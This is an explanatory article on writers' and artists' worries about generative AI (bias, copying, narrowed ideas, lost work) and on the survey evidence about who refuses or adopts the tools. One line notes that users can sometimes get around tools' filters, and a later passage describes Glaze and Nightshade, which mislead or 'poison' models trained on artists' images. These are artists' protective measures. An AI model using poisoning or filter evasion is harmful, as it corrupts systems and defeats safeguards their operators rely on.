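# Writers' and artists' concerns about generative AI: bias, plagiarism, diminished ideas and replacement

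## What the tools do and what creative workers worry about

Generative AI tools produce text, images, sound or video on request, having learned from a large collection of existing works. Language models produce text, and image generators produce pictures from written descriptions. Both came into wide public use in 2022. Since then, novelists, illustrators, screenwriters, designers and other creative workers (people who earn at least part of their living from creative work) have argued over whether to use them. Their four recurring worries are that the tools carry bias into the work, copy other people's work, narrow or weaken ideas, and replace the people who make creative work.

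### How the tools learn and produce new work

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text, converted to numbers, and outputs a probability for every possible next word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. The weights start out random, so the output is gibberish at first. In training, a computer runs the function on a passage, compares its prediction for each next word with the word the author wrote, and adjusts the weights slightly so that the author's word becomes more probable.

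The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) illustrates how a language model learns from text with *Pride and Prejudice*. Training on a character's line that begins "There are few people in England" raises the probability of "people" after "There are few". Training on a sentence in a Lemony Snicket novel that begins "There are few sights" raises the probability of "sights" after the same words. After a vast number of such passages, the model's weights encode how likely each possible next word is, given all the earlier text. To write, the system picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.) Many systems pick partly at random, so the same request can produce two different stories. Developers usually train the model further on a smaller, selected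 set of material so that it follows instructions.

Image generators such as DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion use a technique called diffusion, as Scientific American explains. During training, the computer adds random visual noise to a captioned picture, and the model predicts that noise so that the software can subtract it. Once the predictions are good enough, the system can start from noise and a caption and remove noise step by step until a new picture remains. Other image generators use different methods, but according to *Generative Models of Images*, an explainer on an MIT website, they are all built to produce outputs that look like their training data, the existing works from which they learned.

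That principle is hard to apply when a model retains a particular text or image so closely that it can reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Getting the model to output all or part of the retained work is called extraction. The Copyright Office describes a test with Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Given only the first word, Meta's model Llama 3 put the probability of "green" at 20%, and it gave every word after that a probability above 90%. No general pattern of English predicts those words, so the pattern in the weights must be the sentence itself.

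Generative AI models are trained on enormous amounts of data. Stable Diffusion's developer told the Copyright Office that it had trained the image generator on a filtered set of two billion captioned pictures. Developers of language models take much of their text from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and some have also used pirate libraries. Books3, part of a collection used to train several language models, contains 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

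The company that runs a tool such as ChatGPT can add filters, hidden instructions and web search to the model, and all of these change the output. According to one account that the Copyright Office cites, ChatGPT's hidden instructions ruled out pictures in the style of any artist whose latest work dated from after 1912. Anyone who tests a public tool for copying is therefore testing its filters as well as the model, and users can sometimes get around the filters.

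### From 2022 to late 2026

Creative workers were using software that automates parts of their work long before generative AI. Tsao, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and integration of generative artificial intelligence in creative practices and industries*, mention Photoshop's content-aware fill, which dates from 2010. In 2022, anyone could begin to type a sentence and get a finished-looking picture, and by the end of that year, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a finished-looking page of prose. Competitors followed quickly, as did products for particular trades, such as Sudowrite for fiction.

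In 2022 the best language models could take account of about 1,500 words at a time. Mirowski, Mathewson and colleagues (2022), in *Co-Writing Screenplays and Theatre Scripts with Language Models*, had to work around this limit by generating a script in layers, from a one-sentence premise down to dialogue. By spring 2025 Meta was announcing models with limits of one million and ten million tokens, enough for several novels. New image-generation features arrived in March 2025, and in May the Copyright Office published its report while dozens of lawsuits over training data were pending in American courts. By 2026 researchers were asking professional designers to judge AI-generated advertisements, product videos and working web pages.

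### How a writer or an illustrator uses them

In *The Human Creativity Benchmark*, Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) use a survey of 50 freelancers on the hiring platform Contra to describe three stages that commercial design work tends to follow. In ideation, the designer asks for many rough directions and looks for one worth developing. In the mock-up stage, the tool helps turn the chosen direction into something a client can look at. Refinement covers small corrections to nearly finished work. Across the 57 studies that Tsao and colleagues reviewed, creative professionals mostly used the tools for early conceptual work and did the final production themselves.

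Writers have their own versions of these stages. Participants in *Narrative Keyframing for Generative Creative Writing* (2026) described using AI to get feedback on an outline, check historical details, work on pacing, find the right word and rewrite a sentence that sounded off.

Creative workers also differ in how much of the generated output they keep in their work. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, asks its interviewees to place themselves on a range that runs from taking inspiration only, through redrawing from a generated reference or painting over a generated base, to adopting the generated picture unchanged. Painters at both ends answer "yes" when asked whether they use the tools, which is a good reason to distrust any single figure for use.

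Writing a good prompt (the written request) can be slow and frustrating, and *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (2026) notes that users often cannot tell whether a poor result comes from their wording or from the model. Artists who refuse to use the tools may still have to work with their output. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a 3D artist reports never using image generators personally but receiving generated pictures from clients as a starting point.

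### Four worries, taken apart

Creative workers' worries about generative AI are about as old as the tools. Mirowski and colleagues listed bias, automation and copying as risks before their study began. In *Designing Participatory AI* (Inie, Falk and Tanimoto, 2023), 23 creative professionals added poorer output and a weaker creative process. Each worry combines claims that can be true or false independently.

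Bias can mean stereotyped output, such as casting women as supporting characters or showing one ethnic group in one kind of job. A researcher can check for this by sending a model many neutral prompts and counting how often stereotypes appear. Bias can also mean that one culture's style becomes the default. A story may contain no stereotypes and still follow a Western plot shape that its writer never asked for. Tsao and colleagues report that some architects in developing countries fear a similar "neocolonising" effect, in which imported software brings foreign tastes with it.

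Complaints about plagiarism cover both copying in the output and training on work without permission. Judging the first means checking how closely a new text or picture reproduces an existing one. Mirowski and colleagues cite a useful scale that runs from verbatim copying through paraphrase to taking an idea, with cases becoming harder to prove further along it. The complaint about permission concerns what the developer did in training, and it would stand even if no output resembled anyone's book. Evidence can establish which works a developer took and where it got them, but whether taking them was wrong is a question for ethics and law. Training on licensed work can address the complaint about permission without preventing copying. For example, researchers at Cornell trained the image generator CommonCanvas on about 70 million pictures released for reuse under Creative Commons licences,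 but a model trained this way could still memorise a picture.

Diminished ideas is the vaguest of the four worries. One version is about groups of writers. If a thousand of them consult the same model, their stories may grow more alike. Researchers call this homogenisation, or a fall in idea diversity. Idea diversity is how much the works in a group differ from one another, regardless of how good each one is. Nobody can detect homogenisation by reading a single story, and it could happen even while every story improved. Another version is about the individual writer, whose prose may drift towards the model's or who may lose the ability to do unaided what the tool now does. Testing for this requires following the same people over time, or at least taking the tool away and seeing what they can still do.

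Replacement, which economists call displacement, covers lost tasks, lost commissions, lost jobs and lower pay. Any of these can happen without the others. A staff designer can lose the task of making mock-ups and keep the job. A freelance illustrator can lose half a year's commissions without appearing in any count of layoffs, and a client who still commissions the illustrator may pay less, arguing that a machine has done the rough version. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* reports that illustrators told the Association of Illustrators, a professional body, that they were losing work and income and that the terms and value of commissions were changing. Exposure, by contrast, is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work generative AI could do or help with. A highly exposed occupation may be losing work, gaining it, or neither.

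### What each kind of evidence can show

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | How many respondents hold a fear or report a loss | Whether AI caused the loss, or what people who did not answer think |
| Interview | Why a particular person uses or refuses a tool | How common that reason is |
| Observed writing session | What a writer accepts, changes and deletes | What the same writer does alone, or a year later |
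| Controlled experiment | Whether access to a tool changed the work, if chance decided who got it | Whether the effect holds for other tasks, other models or paid work |
| Test of a model's output | How often a given model stereotypes, copies or repeats itself | How much of that output a creative worker would keep |
| Market data | Whether commissions, job advertisements or pay moved after a tool appeared | Why they moved, unless there is a comparable group that the tool did not affect |

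A survey can show that novelists fear losing income, but not that AI caused a loss. Publishers' budgets and the economy also affect income, and a novelist who loses a contract rarely knows what the publisher did instead.

Surveys have a further weakness, which is that people choose whether to take part, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Jiang and colleagues surveyed 378 professional visual artists, and 54% said that generative AI had reduced their income. In November 2025, Hopkins and colleagues surveyed their 50 freelancers, and 66% reported higher earnings with AI. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited through a convention, trusted artists and social media, and the team warns that presenting the survey as a study of workplace impacts may have drawn stronger and more negative answers. Hopkins and colleagues, most of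 whom work for Contra, paid respondents who were already on the company's network. Both results can be honest, but neither percentage is an estimate for creative workers in general.

Selection also affects studies based on interviews and observation. In *From Pen to Prompt*, Guo, Sathyanarayanan and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 creative writers and observed them at work, which gave detail that a questionnaire can't. But all 18 already used AI, so the sessions can show how willing users work but provide little evidence about whether reluctant writers would start using it.

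The biggest practical problem with the experiments is their age. Developers replace models faster than researchers can publish, so a finding means little without the name of the model tested. The playwrights in Mirowski and colleagues' study worked with Chinchilla, a 2022 model, and some of their complaints about incoherent plots may reflect its 1,500-word memory, a limit that later models do not share. Reviews have the same problem. The 57 studies in Tsao and colleagues' review go no later than March 2025, the month the new image-generation features came out.

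Findings about older models may still apply to newer ones. According to the Copyright Office, memorisation depends partly on a model's size and on duplicates in its training data. A larger successor may therefore copy more, or less if its developer removed the duplicates. Models of the same generation also differ. In a study by Hopkins and colleagues, professionals rated retouched advertising images on a scale up to 5. Seedream 4.5 and Gemini 3's image model scored almost the same for following instructions (4.00 and 4.03), but Seedream scored 3.90 for visual appeal and Gemini 2.97.

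## Why many writers and artists refuse the tools

Creative workers who refuse generative AI tools usually give some mix of three reasons. Companies built the tools from these workers' output without asking, crediting or paying them. The tools now compete with them for buyers. The tools also take away labour that many of these workers see as the source of a novel's or a picture's value.

### The case against the tools

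One illustrator in the survey by Jiang and colleagues tried Midjourney and another image generator, NightCafe, while both were still in testing, but stopped using them after learning that the developers had used artists' pictures without permission. Chris Haughton, an award-winning children's book illustrator, got Midjourney to produce a squirrel "in the style of Chris Haughton", Publishers Weekly reports, and the cover of Haughton's 2010 book *A Bit Lost* appears 88 times in one training dataset. Beeban Kidron, a filmmaker and member of the House of Lords who has campaigned on the issue, argues in The Stage that copyright lets creators control the meaning and integrity of their work as well as earn from it, which implies that paying them afterwards would repair only part of the harm.

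Paul W Fleming, general secretary of the performers' union Equity, finds it "particularly galling" that generated work competes with the people whose work or likeness went into it. The University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, a summary of research by Clementine Collett, reports that some novelists have found books on Amazon under their names that they did not write. The novelist Tracy Chevalier worries about a more ordinary kind of competition, which does not depend on generated novels being as good as human ones. She fears that publishers will choose books that need no advance or royalties, and that readers will buy them if they cost less, much as they buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones.

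Writers and artists defend the labour of making art both because it can improve the work and because they value what people make. Stephen May, who writes historical novels, fears that AI will take the "friction" and "pain" out of a first draft and leave a weaker book. A 3D artist who responded to Inie and colleagues in 2022 said that image generators jump straight to a result and skip the exploration in which happy accidents occur. Both claims are about quality, so a fair comparison of finished work could count against them. Chevalier also speaks of the intrinsic value of human-made work, which such a comparison could not refute, because someone can value a jumper for being hand-knitted even if a machine's stitches are neater.

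### How many refuse, and what they fear

In Jiang and colleagues' survey of 378 visual artists, 99% disliked generative AI (92% strongly), 85% never used it in their work and 88% never used image generators. The team asked the 343 people recruited through social media for evidence that they were professionals, such as a portfolio. Any income from visual art was enough to qualify, though three quarters of respondents made their living mainly from art. The checks make it likely that these people were artists, but don't show that they were typical of artists in general, and well over half lived in the United States.

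Other samples contain fewer refusers. *The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel* (Collett, 2025) reports that 67% of the novelists never use AI. *Creative Industries and GenAI* (Katell, Aitken and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 283 UK creative workers, conducted for the CREAATIF project between June and October 2024, in which 65% had not used generative AI in their work. Among respondents aged 30 or under, 67% had used it, but there were only 33 of them. *Is AI creating a divide among creatives?* (Foley, 2026) describes a survey in which over half of creatives were using AI, with higher adoption among those who could "afford to take the risk". The surveys cover different trades and years, and none of them drew a random sample, so the safest conclusion is that refusal is common but its extent is unknown.

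Refusal also depends on the task. Nearly all the novelists (97%) were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, and 87% felt the same about short sections. The figure fell to 43% for editing and 30% for finding facts. About 20% of the novelists used AI to look up facts, and about 8% used it to edit text they had written without it. Many others regard editing itself as creative work and would never let AI do it.

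Novelists fear losing far more to AI than they have lost so far. Between February and May 2025, Collett surveyed 258 published novelists, nine in ten of them with traditional publishing houses, and 74 literary agents and publishing professionals. The university did not say in its announcement how Collett found the respondents. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, 85% expected it to lower their income, and 39% said it already had. Some of the lost income came from work other than fiction. Most novelists cannot live on novels alone, and Collett says the copywriting and translation work that supports them is becoming scarce. When asked which authors were most at risk, 66% of all respondents described romance writers as "extremely threatened".

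CREAATIF's respondents were also more pessimistic about the future than about the present. Of the 283, 49% said that generative AI had made their work less meaningful, and 68% expected it to. Many already reported declines in job security (68%) and pay (55%), though 31% reported higher productivity. Among self-employed and freelance respondents, 61% said that their pay had suffered, compared with 30% of employees. Katell and colleagues worked with creative unions, which distributed most of the first round of the survey, and three quarters of the respondents were union members. The team also held workshops with 52 freelancers, all recruited through the unions. Union members may be more alert to bad terms than non-members, or may have encountered more of them.

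The largest numbers come from *Brave New World?*, a report that five UK organisations representing authors, illustrators, musicians, photographers and performers launched in January 2026. It pools separate surveys that the organisations ran between 2023 and 2025, covering more than 10,000 people. In it, 86% of authors say that AI has already reduced their earnings, more than twice the share of novelists who told Collett the same. The surveys probably differed in the kinds of writers they reached and in how they worded the question. The organisations were also campaigning for new rules on AI, which is a reason to treat their percentages as what their members reported rather than as estimates for a whole profession.

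According to *AI and Copyright*, by the law firm Wiggin, a still higher share of the report's respondents, 99%, say that somebody has scraped their work without consent. Yet when the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society, which collects fees for writers, surveyed 13,574 of its UK members, 77% did not know whether AI developers had used their work, according to Publishers Weekly. In the CREAATIF survey, 33% lacked the information to say and 30% suspected it but were not sure. Developers disclose little about their training data, so most people who answer "yes" are stating a belief that may well be correct but that few of them can check.

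### When quality was a reason not to worry

Creative professionals surveyed in late 2022 were much calmer. Of the 23 who answered Inie and colleagues, only three said without qualification that they worried about AI replacing their work. Three worried somewhat, six said "not yet" or similar, and nine did not worry at all. Thirteen were excited about what AI could contribute, and only one raised copyright directly. Inie and colleagues recruited through their own networks and social media, and most respondents worked in games, interface design or other fields close to software, so they may have been friendlier to AI than novelists or painters.

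They gave several reasons for their calm. Some argued that AI could produce nothing without human work to learn from and a human to check the results. Others thought their own jobs were too complicated for AI to imitate, especially talking to clients and working out what the problem was. Several thought the output was not good enough. One found nothing "authentic or convincing" in AI art, and another complained that generated images all looked alike.

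By 2025, half of the novelists Collett surveyed expected AI to replace them. The 2022 survey had different respondents, so comparing the two cannot show whether anyone changed their mind. But the tools had improved, and it had plainly become harder for writers to believe that the quality of their work would protect them.

Some refusers still think the output is poor. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that they had tried the tools for still images and short animations and never got a usable result. But poor output no longer reassures people as it did in 2022, because the public may not mind it and clients may choose it for its price. A comics artist in the same survey thinks generated images look awful and finds it demoralising that part of the public doesn't care. A CREAATIF respondent wrote that, whatever the quality, "I cannot compete with 'free'". Another described repeated offers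 to correct machine translations of literary texts for far less than a translator's normal rate, though the translations were so unintelligible that fixing them took more work than starting from scratch.

In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 17% felt positive about the future of their careers, usually because they expected customers to keep valuing human work, thought the disruption would pass, or trusted themselves to adapt. An illustrator and traditional printer said the spread of AI art had brought in more customers.

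### What refusal involves

Generative AI is hard to avoid because software companies keep adding it to programs that artists already use. One graphic designer in Jiang and colleagues' survey has stopped updating Photoshop and keeps having to turn off new features. An illustrator stopped using Adobe's programs, fearing that the company would train AI on clients' work.

Whether artists can afford to refuse generative AI depends partly on their clients. Roughly a third of the artists reported that bosses or clients encouraged its use, a third that they discouraged it, and a third that they did neither. Most of the discouragement came from freelancers' clients, who worried about copyright, confidentiality, quality and their reputations. In some parts of the market, refusing is the commercially safe choice. One comics artist has a "somewhat curated clientele", many of whom come partly because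 the artist does not use AI. A scientific illustrator said that art directors blacklist anyone they catch using it, and a digital artist said that most conventions ban it from the areas where artists sell their work.

Artists with salaried jobs were more likely to feel pressure to use AI. One marketing worker's former boss said employees who wanted a future at the company needed to "embrace" it, even though every department using it reported that it did some things adequately and others much worse. An animator said the use of AI was encouraged so strongly that it felt mandatory. An illustrator avoids discussing AI with managers to keep the peace.

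Some clients press freelancers to work from AI-generated images. In a 2026 Association of Illustrators survey of 549 illustrators, 62% had received such images in a client's brief or mood board, and 36% had been asked to copy, alter or redraw them, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). An artist in a documentary covered in Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) recalled a client who wanted an AI-generated reference image remade in her style. Another artist who voiced doubts about the technology was told to "get over it".

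Writers and artists who refuse the tools also have to prove that they did. One artist in Jiang and colleagues' survey now records the making of most pieces after seeing others falsely accused of using AI. AI-writing detectors offer little protection. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) cites research showing that these detectors are biased against non-native speakers. It also cites reports of authors losing book deals over suspected AI use. Bluemoose Books, a small literary publisher, plans to put an "AI free" stamp on its covers.

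Some artists try to stop developers from learning from work they post online. A program called Glaze makes changes to a picture that are too small for people to notice but make it look to a model like a very different style, so the model learns the artist's style wrongly. Nightshade goes further, turning the picture into a "poison" sample that makes a model trained on it behave unpredictably. Others have moved to Cara, a portfolio site that filters out AI images and tags members' pictures with a request not to scrape them. One writer and illustrator told Katell and colleagues that most of the working day now goes to protecting existing work instead of making new work. In their survey, 56% said they would protect their work if they knew how, and 16% did nothing because they doubted it would help.

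Contracts are often the hardest thing to refuse. A participant in the CREAATIF workshops did not want to sign agreements that allowed AI training but could not afford to keep losing the income. A voice actor asked a company to promise in writing not to sell or clone the recordings. The company said it would do neither, but it declined to sign a clause to that effect and eventually stopped replying. Refusing on principle is much easier for people with savings, a staff job or loyal clients, so the number of people who have agreed to AI terms is a poor measure of how many approve of them.

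### Is "AI" too broad a target?

In November 2026, Luccioni and LaCroix published an objection to blanket hostility toward AI, though they sympathize with the people who feel it and accept that their grievances are real. They argue that "AI" does not name a single thing. The word can refer to a method, a model, an app, a whole industry or a superintelligent machine that does not exist, and people switch between these meanings without noticing. A criticism that is true of one may be false of another. For example, the models most useful for climate research are mostly small predictive programs that use a tiny fraction of the energy of a large language model.

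Luccioni and LaCroix compare the hostility to a moral panic, a term for public outrage at a visible villain that is far out of proportion to the harm done. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's classic account, politicians and newspapers raise the alarm about a marginal group, and the deeper causes of people's anxiety go unexamined. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that this time AI companies' own leaders raise the alarm, because a product that could end civilisation sounds powerful and therefore worth investing in. Protesters who treat AI as a single unstoppable force then advertise it, and draw attention away from the executives who decided to take the books or cut the jobs. Luccioni and LaCroix would prefer critics to name the particular system and harm, and governments to apply existing laws on copyright, negligence and consumer protection.

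Luccioni and LaCroix describe artists as facing contradictory pressures. Employers push them to use AI, peers punish them for it, and they fear both unemployment and false accusation. Luccioni and LaCroix think the result is a "massive rejection of the technology as a whole", and they cite the 99% and 85% figures from Jiang and colleagues' survey as evidence.

That survey is weak support for the claim, because Jiang and colleagues asked about generative AI and not about AI in general. Some respondents also distinguished between uses of AI. One 3D artist uses it to transcribe meetings, and a designer uses ChatGPT to find marketing keywords. Isabelle Doran, who runs the Association of Photographers, says in its press release *Brave New World?* (2026) that the association's concern is "specifically" with generative AI. Illustrators' representatives made a similar distinction at the launch, and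 Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes their position as a demand for fairness, not a rejection of technology. In Collett's study, 80% of respondents agreed that AI benefits parts of society.

An opponent can also point out that a moral panic requires an exaggerated harm. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves list data appropriation, intellectual property theft and labour exploitation among the real conflicts that talk of catastrophe hides. Illustrators and novelists complain about these problems, and very few of them worry about the end of civilisation.

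The objection has more force against the phrase "generative AI", which still groups together harms that need different remedies. Licensing training data, for example, would not address lost commissions. A dislike rate of 99% cannot show which of these harms bothered people most. Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work, one of CREAATIF's partners, argues in Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* that creative workers are suffering from the business models behind generative AI, not from the technology itself. If so, the remedy lies in contracts, payment and enforcement.

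Unlicensed training, cheap competition and the skipped creative process are each reason enough for an illustrator not to use Midjourney, so the illustrator doesn't have to decide which harm is worst. The distinctions matter more when the illustrator asks a government to act. *Brave New World?* separates the harms in its demands, calling for consent, payment and disclosure of training data, but not for a ban.

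## Why other writers and artists use the tools, some of them reluctantly

Some creative workers use generative AI tools willingly, because the tools save time, help start a draft or offer options. Others use them because a manager expects it, or because they fear losing work to colleagues who use them. Plenty of people have both kinds of reasons, and many of them share an objection with those who refuse to use the tools: they object to how companies built them.

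### The case for using them

The novelist Anthony Horowitz uses ChatGPT "all the time" for research but "would never put two words from AI next to one another", according to Gulf Today's *The authors who admit to using AI* (2026). For a scene set in 1933, he learned from AI that passengers landing at Croydon Aerodrome went first to a medical station. He took the description of a passport from a book and invented the relationship between the mother and son. Horowitz checks every fact, having once asked AI for the plot of one of his own novels and received the wrong plot.

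The journalist Katie Prescott had to absorb about 2,000 pages of accounting judgment, plus trial transcripts, for a biography of the technology entrepreneur Mike Lynch. She loaded them into Google's NotebookLM, which answers questions about uploaded documents. It found three passing references to a Winnie the Pooh-themed presentation in transcripts she might not have read to the end. Prescott says a keyword search would not have found them.

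The crime writer Ajay Chowdhury goes further and asks ChatGPT for ideas, such as how a captive might escape a killer's trap with only fertiliser and gardening tools. He discards about 95% of the suggestions and writes the novels himself, partly because he thinks AI writes badly and partly because he sees no point in having it write them. His way of working is a good argument for the tools, because discarding most suggestions takes only a few minutes and one he keeps may give him an idea he would not have had alone.

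Many writers report similar habits in *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), a survey of 1,190 writing professionals and 291 fiction authors by Gotham Ghostwriters, an American ghostwriting agency. Of the professionals, 61% used AI at least sometimes. Among those users, 68% brainstormed with it and 63% had it generate text that they then edited, but only 7% published generated text without significant editing. One technical writer said the biggest benefit was getting past "blank screen syndrome". Of the users, 74% said AI made them more productive, and the average gain users reported was 31%. While 43% thought their writing had improved, 9% thought it had got worse. These are the writers' own impressions, not measurements of their speed or the quality of their work.

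The fiction authors who use AI want very different things from it. One photographs handwritten notebook pages and has ChatGPT turn them into editable text, which few writers who refuse to use AI would mind. Another has ideas for at least 60 books and finds the human pace of one a year too slow. Publishing them all would put that author in competition with novelists who still take a year to write each book.

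Horowitz also answers the charge that using the tools makes him complicit in the taking of authors' books, probably including his own. He says that food and clothes are compromised too, and nobody could live without them. Someone who refuses to use the tools can reply that ChatGPT is much easier to give up than food. Horowitz's argument works better against the idea that using any tainted product is wrong than against a boycott of one product.

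### What Adobe and Anthropic found

Two of the fullest accounts of willing users come from companies that sell the tools, Adobe (Photoshop and the image generator Firefly) and Anthropic (the language model Claude).

Adobe's *How Creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) surveyed nearly 2,000 designers, illustrators, photographers, video professionals and independent creators in the United States, Britain and Japan, and sorted them into four groups by their attitudes toward AI and how they use it.

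| Adobe's name for the group | Share of respondents | Use AI daily | Feeling about AI in creative work | Effect on their own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Middle | 41% | 25% | 51% mostly open, 27% excited | 86% positive |
| AI Champions | 25% | 47% | 85% excited | 78% very positive |
| Enthusiastic Converts | 24% | 32% | 58% excited, 36% mostly open | 90% positive |
| Deliberate Skeptics | 10% | 4% | 50% sceptical, 39% against | 56% negative |

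Most members of the Pragmatic Middle use AI every week and say it has helped them, yet 92% believe that developers should not train AI on artists' work without consent. That is close to the 97% among the sceptics, who avoid the tools.

The group sizes are less trustworthy. Adobe ended the survey for anyone who was not at all familiar with AI, and it describes the Pragmatic Middle as "still reachable", as a company would describe potential customers. Among illustrators and artists in the survey, 42% were excited about AI and 25% were sceptical or against it. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 99% disliked generative AI, probably because the two surveys reached different people.

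Adobe's figures also suggest that creative workers use AI for tasks they enjoy, not only for dull ones. Among professionals who brainstorm as part of their work, 54% find it very enjoyable and 83% use AI for it. Among those who organise files, only 23% find it very enjoyable and 65% use AI for it. Most brainstormers still do much of the task themselves, though. AI helps 45% of them with some aspects and performs the whole task for only 10%.

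Anthropic (2025) had a version of Claude interview 125 creative professionals, nearly half of them writers, for 10 to 15 minutes each. Of the participants, 97% said that AI saved them time, and 68% said it raised the quality of their work. One web content writer's daily output had risen from 2,000 polished words to more than 5,000. A photographer's turnaround time had fallen from 12 weeks to about three, which left time for edits that the photographer might previously have missed.

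All 125 said they wanted to stay in control, but many admitted that they sometimes didn't. One artist described the mix as "60% AI, 40% my ideas", and a musician conceded that a plugin had most of the control. Anthropic has other evidence that people may overestimate their part. In its wider set of interviews, 65% of participants said AI's main role was to help them with a task rather than do it for them, but when Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude, only 47% of tasks fitted that description. Although the company notes that the two groups may have differed, and that people may rework the output after the conversation ends, users' confidence that they made the decisions is still weak evidence that they did.

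Anthropic recruited its participants from websites where people do small tasks for pay, and it warns that this may have favoured people who already liked AI. The participants also knew that an AI system was interviewing them. Even so, many spoke of economic worries, and 70% said they had to manage other people's disapproval of AI. One creative director who no longer hires a $2,000-a-day product photographer said, "my gain is another creative's loss".

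### When refusing costs too much

One artist told Anthropic they feared they would never be able to give up the tools, and might also have to sell what the tools produce, "just to keep up in the marketplace". Reluctant users like this artist are mainly weighing the use of the tools against losing work, and how good the tools are is secondary.

For staff, the pressure often comes from managers. In Gotham Ghostwriters' survey, 67% of writers at companies and larger agencies had decided for themselves to use AI, 19% had managers who suggested it and 14% had managers who required it. Jiang and colleagues found that visual artists who had used image generators often did so under pressure from employers or because a client had used one. Only a handful actively chose to use them. A third of all the artists said people now expected their work sooner, and 57% said they had lost bargaining power.

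Employers and clients may also expect writers to fill some of the time that AI saves with more work. Among the heaviest users in Gotham Ghostwriters' survey, who used AI every day and for at least six kinds of task a week, 37% said that managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time, compared with 16% of nonusers. The difference could also arise because writers who face such demands turn to AI to meet them.

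Of the 806 freelancers and people at small agencies in the same survey, 40% said that AI had reduced their income. This included 31% of the heaviest users, 42% of occasional users and 44% of nonusers, so occasional use seems to have made little difference. A quarter of the heaviest users reported higher incomes. Gotham Ghostwriters warns that writers who don't use AI risk "being left behind", and notes that across all the writing professionals surveyed, the heaviest users had a median income of $120,100, compared with $73,400 for nonusers. But 26% of content marketing writers were heavy users, compared with 2% of copy editors, so part of the income gap may be a difference between trades, and the survey cannot show that AI raised anyone's pay.

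The writers who used AI most were almost as likely as nonusers to have considered giving up their careers because of changes brought on by AI (22% compared with 24%). The heaviest users were less pessimistic about the future of the profession, but 51% of them still expected opportunities for writers to shrink within five years, compared with 82% of nonusers.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026) gives the clearest account of why someone might use a tool they expect to harm them. Between May and August 2025, Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers who find clients through platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Not all of them did creative work, since nine of the 30 were software developers and one did small website tasks. The other 20 worked in design, media, marketing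 and writing. Sixteen of them used the tools, and nine of those 16 also said AI was replacing work.

Of the 16 people who saw AI replacing work, 11 thought it threatened beginners, basic tasks or other sectors rather than themselves. A digital marketer said AI would replace "those who cannot do anything". A web developer thought it was bad for graphic design and content writing but that web work was still in demand.

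Hasan calls their position an "adoption bind". Designers start using AI to keep up with each other, and a logo that once took days now takes minutes. Clients know this and offer less. A designer who refuses the tools faces the same lower price and takes longer to earn it, so adoption still makes sense for each designer even though it lowers everyone's pay. One freelancer described an unwritten rule in his community against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but designers now charge one, two or three. Another said that clients justify low offers by telling her, "I can do this with AI, too." This threat can push the price down even if the client couldn't make anything usable.

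The bind is plausible, but Hasan presents it as something to test. Only three participants described pressure on prices directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered what they charged. The freelancer who described the collapse of the five-dollar rule blamed inexperienced competitors first, then template sites such as Canva and AI. Most participants were students, whom Hasan recruited through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. If he is right about clients, however, freelancers could not escape the bind by agreeing to refuse the tools, because clients would still have them.

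Writers can compete with AI and use it at the same time. *Rivalry as a Craft*, a paper from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, describes interviews with 25 experienced professional writers. Some resisted AI by making their human labour visible or finding audiences that value it, and some lowered the quality of their work to match AI's speed. Others used AI to generate alternatives or get past a block. *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes*, Tandon's 2026 follow-up with 403 professional writers, found that those who treated AI as both a competitor and a partner had the best long-term outcomes. This is an association, and writers whose careers are going well may find it easier to do both.

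### Commercial work adopts, fine art resists

Creative workers' use of the tools depends a good deal on their field. In their review of 57 studies, Tsao and colleagues rate adoption as high in content marketing, graphic design and concept art, moderate in genre fiction and technical writing, and low in literary fiction, personal essays, traditional fine art and classical music. They conclude that the closer a field is to traditional ideas of "pure" creativity, the less it uses AI. Genre and literary novels make similar technical demands, but genre novelists adopt the tools more readily because they face more market pressure.

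Tsao and colleagues explain the pattern by the kind of knowledge a field relies on and the kind of product it makes. The knowledge may be explicit, meaning that people can write it down as rules or steps, or they may know it through practice and the senses. The product may be a digital file or a physical object. They expect adoption to be highest where the knowledge is explicit and the product digital, as in commercial graphic design, and lowest where the knowledge comes through practice and the product is physical, as in sculpture. Literary fiction fits only half of this scheme, since a novel can be as digital as an advertisement. Fiction writers' resistance must come from the value that writers and readers place on an individual voice.

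The ratings are the reviewers' judgments, based mostly on small studies of what people said about themselves, but Gotham Ghostwriters' figures show a similar pattern. AI use was highest among writers who put business leaders' ideas into articles and books (84%), and was 73% in public relations and content marketing. It was much lower among journalists (44%), fiction authors (42%) and copy editors (33%). Nearly half of the fiction authors never used AI, while 23% used it every day. The book-promotion service BookBub found a similar split among the authors it surveyed: about 45% used generative AI, 48% did not and had no plans to, and 7% might.

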